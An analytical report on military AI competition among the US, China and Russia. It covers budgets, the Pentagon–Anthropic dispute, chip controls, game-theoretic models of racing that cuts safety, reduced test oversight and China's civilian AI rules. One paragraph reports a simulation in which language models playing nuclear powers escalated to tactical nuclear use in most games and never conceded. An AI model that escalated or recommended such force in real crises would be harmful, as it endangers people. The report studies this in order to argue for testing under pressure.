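On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would both buy drones and manage their use in operations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan alongside the bottlenecks that have slowed the Pentagon's purchases of cheap drones. An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new command of this type requires a law, but if Congress does not pass one, the two officials who signed the memo expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

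### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's order that contracts permit "any lawful use" conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main suppliers. Anthropic was the first company to put its most advanced models on classified government networks, and it won a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. The company restricted the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down when it refused to waive those restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

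Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's power to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

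Both sides of the dispute over AI suppliers' restrictions on the Pentagon can appeal to competition with China. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, told The Cipher Brief that treating American AI companies as security risks was "a strategic gift to Beijing". An official who thinks a supplier's restrictions could hamper the forces in wartime would say the same of leaving them in place. The dispute is therefore poor evidence on whether fear of China drives American policy. It is better evidence of how the Pentagon views restraint, because the Pentagon treated a supplier's limits on what it could do with a model as a threat.

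### China

Chinese official statements set out a general direction but give few details. The 2019 defence white paper declared that "intelligent warfare" was "on the horizon". PLA writers speak of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout command, weapons and logistics, giving the advantage to the side that decides faster and better. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to The Cipher Brief, the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 says Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, which largely matches China's own published goal.

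Observers could see the outside of the drones in the Beijing parade of September 2025, but they could not tell from the display whether the software worked or how many the PLA had ordered.

A more serious allegation concerns what American officers call a kill web, a network that passes data from satellites, aircraft and ships to whichever weapon can best use it. A warship sailing at 30 knots covers ten nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a missile fired from a great distance needs fresh coordinates while it is in the air. The sensors produce more data than people can sift in that time, so AI sorts it and proposes a weapon, much as it does in Maven. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, said that China had built its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project of this type, and that over the past year the PLA had added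 AI to it much faster than expected. Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*, quotes him at length, but Rounds gave no figures and cited no document.

In January 2024 a commercial satellite photographed a full-scale target shaped like an American *Ford*-class aircraft carrier on a desert range in Xinjiang. The PLA is evidently preparing to attack carriers, but the photograph can't show whether the PLA's network could find one in the open ocean.

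China's civilian companies supply part of the technology. The Cipher Brief says central direction lets the government draw civilian AI firms into the PLA's modernisation. Its clearest example is a finding by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which is critical of Beijing, that the AI company DeepSeek was involved in modernising the PLA's healthcare. Hospital software is very different from software that selects targets, and an American army hospital might well buy the same thing. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out that China has models that are not public, so the true gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than comparisons of public models suggest. A Chinese company that wanted to impose Anthropic's conditions would have no independent court to turn to.

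### Russia

The war in Ukraine gives outsiders an unusually close look at Russian weapons, because drones come down on Ukrainian territory and engineers take them apart. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. It contained a Chinese-made minicomputer built around a module from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Engineers observed the hardware, but the account of what the software does is an enemy's allegation, as is the American officials' account of the Lancet.

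Both claims are plausible, because electronic jamming gives each army a strong reason to automate its drones. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and if the enemy jams the signal in the last few hundred metres, the drone misses. A drone with software that can recognise a tank and hold course towards it no longer needs the signal, and letting it choose the tank as well takes fairly little further work. Russian engineers would have this reason to automate drones even if the United States and China had no military AI.

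The official record on Russia mostly covers how its armed forces are organised. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. Russia's defence minister announced a similar branch that December, and it existed by November 2025.

### Testing for reaction

A decision counts as a reaction if the state would probably have decided differently had its rival done nothing. This can't be tested directly, so we have to judge from which rival the decision-makers named, which side moved first, and whether another reason would have been enough by itself.

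| Decision | Reason given in public | What the sequence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, August 2023 | China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people | A reaction to China, mainly to its conventional forces |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Unnamed "adversaries" and the pace of commercial AI | American industry sets much of the pace |
| US drone request, April 2026 | Lessons of recent conflicts | Battlefield need, after Replicator's difficulties |
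| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Ukraine's experience | Follows the Ukrainian and Russian drone branches |
| China's sensor-to-missile network | None that names the American project | Later than the American version, if Rounds is right |
| Russian drones that pick targets | None | An answer to Ukrainian jamming |

Replicator, a drone programme, is the clearest American example of a reaction to China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, presented it as a way to overcome China's advantage in mass, using drones to counter the ships and missiles China builds. That fits the definition of an arms race, which concerns military strength in general, but it is weak evidence of an AI race, in which each side would be responding to the other's AI.

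Hegseth's strategy is harder to classify. He calls military AI a race in several places but names no other country, and he attributes the race to the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector. The department must field new models within a month of release, which means keeping up with American AI companies at least as much as with China. Two of the seven projects do respond to rivals. Ender's Foundry improves simulations to stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence, which usually means information about foreign equipment, into weapons "in hours not years". If it came close to that goal, the department would routinely build weapons in reaction to foreign equipment, and analysts would have much less time to discover that an estimate was wrong.

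In April 2024, the US Air Force chose Anduril to build prototypes of its combat drone, some 17 months before China showed its own at the Beijing parade. The parade may have caused some of the later hurry, but it can't have caused the decision to build the drone.

With kill webs the order is reversed. Rounds said that the Americans had been working on theirs "for a long, long time", so the PLA's network, which a senator now presents as a reason for alarm, may be an imitation. That would be close to the loop McNamara described. But any force that wants to hit moving ships with long-range missiles needs such a network, whether or not its enemy has one, so China may instead be reacting to American carriers, which are much older than military AI.

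The reasons governments give publicly are weak evidence of whether they are reacting to each other. The Senate Appropriations Committee opens its case for the budget with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then moves on to thin stocks of munitions, limited factory capacity and slow procurement. But legislators who mainly wanted to revive factories would also have reason to mention foreign threats first. Saying nothing can also mislead, because a programme designed to counter a specific Chinese weapon is among the most likely to be secret. Describing it would reveal to Beijing what American intelligence knows. The $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and the classified annex to Hegseth's strategy may include such programmes. The public record therefore probably understates how much the United States reacts to its rivals, and it could understate China's reactions even more, because China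 publishes far less.

### Smaller wars as demonstrations

Hegseth's appeal to Ukraine supports the argument of Kempkey and colleagues that smaller wars speed up military competition by showing what works. They count a great power's war against a weaker state as a smaller war, and they describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. States also have many wars to learn from. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946.

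American documents support this. The Department of War cites the lessons of recent conflicts to justify buying small attack drones in large numbers, and the Senate committee complains that the armed forces have been slow to apply those lessons.

But wars also use up the money. According to Newsroom America, Rogers said any one-time bill would have to shrink to deal with the defence budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. The Senate Appropriations Committee offers $47.2 billion for munitions, more than seven times what it offers for drones and counter-drone defences. In 2026, at least, the fighting seems to have benefited missile production more than autonomy. It is also unclear how much of what spreads from war zones is AI. In a passage on terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They write that war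 zones have so far passed on human skill, not knowledge of AI.

Shared lessons from the war in Ukraine make it hard to tell whether states are in an arms race. If Washington and Beijing both conclude from the war that they need hundreds of thousands of cheap drones, their programmes will grow together even if neither is reacting to the other. A promise of restraint from one would then not slow the other, which would still want the drones for the next war. Over time, mutual reaction would add to the effect of the shared lessons, because each side would have to prepare for the other's new drones. Kempkey and colleagues add that the danger of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. The American budget request includes $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion for stopping them, which suggests that the Pentagon expects defences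 to work against at least some attacks.

### Slowing the rival with chip controls

A state can also try to stay ahead by holding its rival back. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI. Horacio Rozanski, head of the defence contractor Booz Allen, made the military case for the restrictions in December 2026, arguing that anyone building AI into a network for directing fire would use chips such as Nvidia's H200 or the newer Blackwell line. His company sells AI to the government, so he has a commercial interest in the competition, but his technical point is reasonable.

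The policy has been inconsistent. The Cipher Brief reported after the May 2026 Beijing summit that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy H200s, but none of the chips had arrived. To support its own chipmakers, Beijing was quietly steering the companies away from the purchases. Chinese companies had also been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. On 19 November, the United States restricted this practice with a rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

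The controls appear to be hurting Chinese AI companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. China is responding by replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

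The controls should hinder the PLA most in building the largest models and hardly at all in building cheap autonomous weapons. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in one place, which are hard to hide and hard to replace. Guiding a drone takes one small module, and the Nvidia part in the Russian V2U suggests how easily such modules get past controls. The Cipher Brief estimates that Chinese models lag by three to seven months and, like Scharre, considers a gap of that size almost meaningless for armed forces that adopt AI so slowly. If so, adding some months to the lag would change little on the battlefield. The argument is weaker for cyber operations, where a government can use a better model almost as soon as it has one.

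Richardson's equations show how such a policy could also cancel its own effect. In the worked example, with both reaction coefficients at 0.5, both sides settled at 20. Suppose China is state Y and the controls make arming a quarter more burdensome for it, raising *b* from 1 to 1.25. China then settles at 15 and the United States at 17.5, both less than before. Now suppose the controls also convince Beijing that it must arm whatever Washington does, raising *h* from 10 to 15. Both sides return to exactly 20. These numbers are invented, but Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for chips it was allowed to buy suggests that the second effect exists. It gave up computing power in the short run to depend less on the United States later, though a wish to protect Chinese industry would explain the same choice, and the two motives are hard to separate.

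The American approvals suggest that military rivalry does not override everything else. A government in an all-out arms race would be unlikely to license the sale of chips that its own contractors describe as suitable for weapons.

### Does the record amount to an arms race?

Scharre's objection in 2021 rested on Wallace's spending test, which the April request would partly meet. Bloomberg Government calculates that the Pentagon's total would rise by 42 per cent in one year. The $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy would equal about 10 per cent of the 2026 budget, which is where Wallace's range for arms races begins. But the drone money is a "multi-year investment", so the yearly increase would be smaller, and Congress does not seem willing to pay. The Senate committee's bill comes to about $1.07 trillion, roughly 5 per cent above the 2026 total before inflation. Other bills cover military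 construction, so the true increase is somewhat higher, but it is still close to Wallace's normal rate.

Wallace also requires abnormal growth on both sides at once. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, which is above the rate he treats as normal but below his threshold for abnormal growth. The budget has no separate line for AI. Many outsiders think that China actually spends more than it announces, but that does not necessarily mean its spending is growing faster. Russia's spending has climbed much more steeply since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, for reasons that have little to do with American AI. On the published figures, the United States and China do not meet Wallace's criteria.

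An arms race is ordinarily defined as a build-up by states largely in response to one another. Russia and Ukraine clearly meet this definition in drones and jamming, although they are also already at war. The United States and China meet it in part. Replicator was an American response to China's advantage in numbers, the PLA is preparing to sink American carriers, and each side now has reason to hurry because of the other's combat drones. It is hard to show from the public record that the two countries are building military AI as a whole largely in response to each other, because commercial progress and the example of Ukraine explain many American decisions, and the reasons for Chinese decisions are mostly unknown.

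The main limit on the American build-up at the moment is a disagreement in Congress about which bill should pay for the drones, not a treaty or a safety rule. A single vote could remove that limit.

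## How a race can lead states to cut safety, and how knowing the rival changes this

Competition can affect how carefully a state builds weapons as well as how many it builds. While one state tests a targeting system against decoys, its rival may put a similar system into service untested. Scharre's warning about untested systems is based on this trade-off between testing and speed, which several researchers have modeled mathematically since 2013. The models differ on whether states become more or less careful when they learn how strong their rivals are, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

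### A model of trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team could be a company or a state. Their model uses these quantities:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety (s) is the level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is the only thing a team chooses.
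- The upper limit µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so it helps less when capabilities range up to 4 than when they range up to 1.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- The number of teams is n.

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

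Take two bitterly hostile states, so that n = 2 and e = 1, and let µ = 2.

Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Each extra win is worth s, so it gains sε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and it loses ε/2 by making those wins less safe. The loss exceeds the gain whenever s is below 1, so both states settle on full precautions and there is no disaster.

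Now suppose each state knows only its own capability, x. If its rival follows the same rule, its chance of winning is x − s. It therefore maximises s(x − s) by choosing s = x/2. A state with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, while one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The stronger state always wins, and the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs is one third.

In the final case, both states' capabilities are public, and Δ is the leader's advantage. Because the weaker state regards losing as no better than disaster, it would give up every precaution if that let it win. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore limit its safety level to Δ, or to 1 if its lead is greater than 1. The average risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

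The general solutions, with safety never going above 1, are:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are for e = 1 and µ = 2. In this case, having more competitors makes the race much more dangerous and makes information matter less.

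### Why information can raise the danger

Particular pairs of states show more than the averages do. These are the risks of disaster for the same two hostile states:

| Their capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

Publishing capabilities makes a lopsided race safe, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. It makes a close race very dangerous, because the leader can see that any precaution might make it lose. With µ = 2, three-quarters of possible pairs are close enough for the leader to give up some safety.

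When capabilities are private, only weak states take large risks, and a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. As µ rises, races between two weak states become rare faster than close races do. With µ = 4, the risk is about 8 per cent when capabilities are private and 23 per cent when they are public.

Even in this model, knowing the rival's capabilities sometimes lowers the risk. If enmity is only 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 56 per cent when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public. A state that is less opposed to its rival's success has less reason to take risks once it sees that it is behind.

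The model also makes secrecy look less harmful than it has been in practice. Its teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, but they know the true range of possible capabilities and make no systematic errors. A planner who assumes McNamara's "worst plausible case" may treat the rival as exactly level, which in the public case means Δ = 0 and no precautions. Secrecy combined with worst-case planning can therefore lead a state with a capability of 1.8 to abandon safety, as it would in a close race, even if its rival's capability is only 0.4.

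### When openness makes a race safer

In Armstrong's model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

exp(mkᵢ) / (exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1, 92 per cent if m is 5 and 99 per cent if m is 10.

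Less decisive races are usually safer, because giving up a precaution adds less to a state's chance of winning. Low decisiveness can also reverse the effect of openness. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When capabilities are public and the race is close, both sides cut safety because a tiny lead decides the result. Once luck can overturn a tiny lead, both quickly restore their precautions, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

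The crossover at 6 is specific to those settings, and the difference does not necessarily keep growing as m rises. In the limit where the higher score always wins, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are private or public.

Both models may fit ordinary weapons poorly. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states developing the next fighter jet or tank would be unlikely to cut many corners even against a bitter rival, because they would lose little by coming second. By that reasoning, states competing to build a slightly better drone should not be very reckless either. The models fit best where leaders expect one side to gain a large and lasting advantage, as some expect from artificial general intelligence.

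But in these models, only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes them too optimistic about armies. Both sides can field faulty systems, and an accident with either side's could start a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore solve a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Each state then bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit, so both are less careful. If both sides' precautions matter equally, the risk in the worked example where neither state has any information rises from zero to 50 per cent.

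They also consider rivals that are less concerned about disasters, and suggest that autocracies may be such rivals because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In the model, a cautious state becomes less careful when it races against such a rival. They assume this difference between regimes and do not test it.

The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as a case where secrecy led a state that thought it was behind to take risks. But the United States responded mainly by building more missiles, so the case provides little evidence about whether races lead states to cut safety.

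Their account of the atomic bomb is more relevant. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and the United States was working in secret and spending heavily. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why the test went ahead then.

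Openness can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard, in return, does not pursue one kind of technology. The two sides will sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement, because each loses something by breaking it.

Knowing how careful a rival is could have a different effect from knowing how capable it is. A state might keep testing its drones if it could see its rival doing the same, even if it would be safer if neither knew whose drones were better.

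### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a large prize, but unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

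The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players in the 90 per cent group were no more careful than those in the 60 per cent group, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, being behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction.

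The results fit the idea that carelessness spreads by imitation. They can't show whether secrecy would stop it, because every player could see the rival's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a military accident would harm other people.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, often argue that no state would choose to stop while its rival could continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when that is true. Two states each choose either to race, with safety s = 0.85 and so a 15 per cent risk of disaster if they win, or to pause, with s = 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from losing control of the AI, and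 unlike in Armstrong's model, it can make a disaster much worse than losing. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the more the result depends on luck.

If its rival pauses, the weaker state also does best to pause when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × P − 1

P is the stronger state's chance of winning if both behave alike, and B, the boost from racing against a state that has paused, equals (1 − s)/σ. The weaker state would pause even if its rival raced when

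C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × P − 1

The stronger state has lower thresholds, so the weaker one decides whether a mutual pause lasts. These are the weaker state's thresholds for C, where 1 is the value of a safe win:

| Situation | Pauses if its rival does | Pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
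| The same as the first row, but the rival has a 90% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two evenly matched states can both pause out of self-interest if each thinks that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, but above 8.9 a pause no longer depends on trust. A mutual pause is harder when the states are less evenly matched, because the weaker one would need to gamble to win.

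The result contradicts the claim that racing is always the selfish choice, but it does not show that a moratorium is close. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and more safely, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban. Each state must also know whether the other has really paused. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but they do not model this effect.

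They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. Hegseth's January strategy suggests otherwise, since it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

A high cost of failure does not guarantee restraint either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. *The Suicide Region* (Tan) uses a similar logic of getting in first to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic. The case for a pause is even weaker for ordinary weapons.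 A government would rarely think a faulty drone worse than losing a war, so C would be low and the formula would favour racing.

### How a safety warning can speed up a rival

If a developer discovers that its own system is dangerous, a public warning helps others protect themselves, but it may also reveal to a competitor that the developer has pulled ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two AI laboratories, one that can publish verifiable evidence of a danger and another that decides whether to speed up its research.

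Let q be the probability that a laboratory with such evidence is at an advanced stage. Speeding up gains the rival v_H if the first laboratory is advanced and v_L if it is not. It costs c, plus an extra h once the danger is confirmed, because rushing then carries more risk. The rival does better to speed up if it thinks the chance that the first laboratory is advanced is at least

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

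Ding proves that laboratories' warnings sometimes cause the rival to accelerate if q > u, and never do otherwise. The condition q > u means that the progress a warning implies matters more to the rival than the danger it proves. In his example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. Since q is 0.7, warnings can make the rival accelerate.

The rival does not always accelerate after a warning, because it knows that advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose from being chased, are less likely to report a danger. In one version of the example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories that find a danger report it, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and the rival accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings. On balance, the warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. If a larger outside reward leads to more reports, the rival accelerates after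 every warning and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

If a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the risk overall, because it would keep quiet if they didn't. A laboratory rewarded for publicity or compliance may warn even when doing so doesn't reduce the risk. In the example, adding a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem reduces acceleration after public warnings from 61 to 8 per cent and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large.

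Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives trusted users access for cybersecurity work. But that programme had been running since February, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

The same logic could apply to states. A government that reports a malfunction in an autonomous weapon also reveals that it has one, so it has a similar reason to keep quiet, even when a warning would be useful. But Ding's warnings come with proof, while a closed state would find it harder to convince a rival that its warning was genuine. The rival might think the warning was meant to slow it down.

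### Have armed forces cut testing because of a rival?

The best-documented reduction in military testing oversight took place in the United States. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, which check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to shrink from 94 people to 46 (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. The testing office's staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to watch, some in fields they did not know well, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

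Halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office is strong evidence that oversight has weakened. It is weaker evidence that weapons are less safe, because the armed services still run the tests themselves. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the cut might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

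Hegseth's order is also only loosely linked to rivalry with China. In his memo, he complained that redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and he presented the order as a way to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Fear of China could explain the wish for speed, but an official who only wanted a smaller bureaucracy could have given the same reasons. The order also covered weapons in general, not AI in particular.

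In a January 2026 speech about the new AI strategy, Hegseth named "test and evaluation" among the barriers that his department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy calls military AI a race, so competition is at least part of the stated reason for easing these requirements. However, neither document identifies a system that skipped a test because China was about to field something similar.

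Comparable cuts in China or Russia could easily escape notice, so the lack of known cases there is weak evidence that none have occurred. The public record shows only that one major power has reduced oversight of testing and now describes some testing requirements as obstacles in a race. Nobody has shown how much of this it would have done without a rival.

An experiment with language models suggests what could go wrong if armed forces used them in crises before understanding how they behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons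 in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when simulated accidents escalated choices by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of those without one, though time pressure may not fully explain the difference because the scenarios also differed. The games were few and had no human players for comparison, and newer models have replaced all three. The results don't show how likely a real system would be to recommend a nuclear strike, but they do show that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which is a reason to test it under pressure before an army relies on it.

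## Which AI rules closed states publish, and which they do not

Outsiders know that the Pentagon halved its testing-oversight office because the order became public and congressional auditors examined its effects. They have no comparable information about the PLA. China does publish many binding AI rules, often with earlier drafts, as well as lists of the companies that have registered under them. But nearly all of these rules govern firms that offer AI to the Chinese public, and a reader cannot learn from them who must approve a drone's attack.

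### China's civilian rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has issued its AI rules one application at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover software that picks the videos, search results or products a user sees. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a legal overview for companies, lists the main duties. A company must let users switch off personalised recommendations, explain the basic logic behind them and offer a restricted mode for minors. It may not use what it knows about a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices.

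Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual people, followed in January 2023. They apply to both the suppliers of the technology and the services that use it, and they require a prominent label on content that could mislead the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect that August. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they require lawful, good-quality training data, a security assessment before public release, and content consistent with "core socialist values".

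The CAC usually publishes a draft for comment, and the text can change as a result. The draft generative AI measures would have made providers ask users to register their real identities, but the final version dropped that language, according to the Library of Congress (2023). In December 2025 the CAC sought comments on rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Its notice, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), gave an email address, a postal address and about four weeks to reply. The CAC adopted the rules in April 2026 and they came into force on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance*. Outsiders can compare a draft with the final text, but they usually can't tell who persuaded the CAC to change it.

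A company must also file its algorithm with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules don't define either condition. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that, in practice, the duty covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including foreign ones. The company uploads its business licence, the identity papers of the person responsible for the algorithm, and a self-assessment of security risks on a template that varies with the type of algorithm. It also describes the product, including the number of monthly users.

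A large model needs more paperwork, including rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials from the local CAC office then consult the company and test the model, sometimes over several rounds, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage. A company that passes receives a filing number, which some app stores require before listing an app. Applications that only call an already filed model go through a simpler registration. By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

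The public sees very little of what companies submit. For each algorithm, the CAC publishes its name and category, the company, the application, the main purpose and the filing number. It releases these entries in batches of Word documents, with no way to search them all at once. Pi and colleagues compiled the batches by hand and counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Even these short entries can be informative. DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before it released the model that made it famous.

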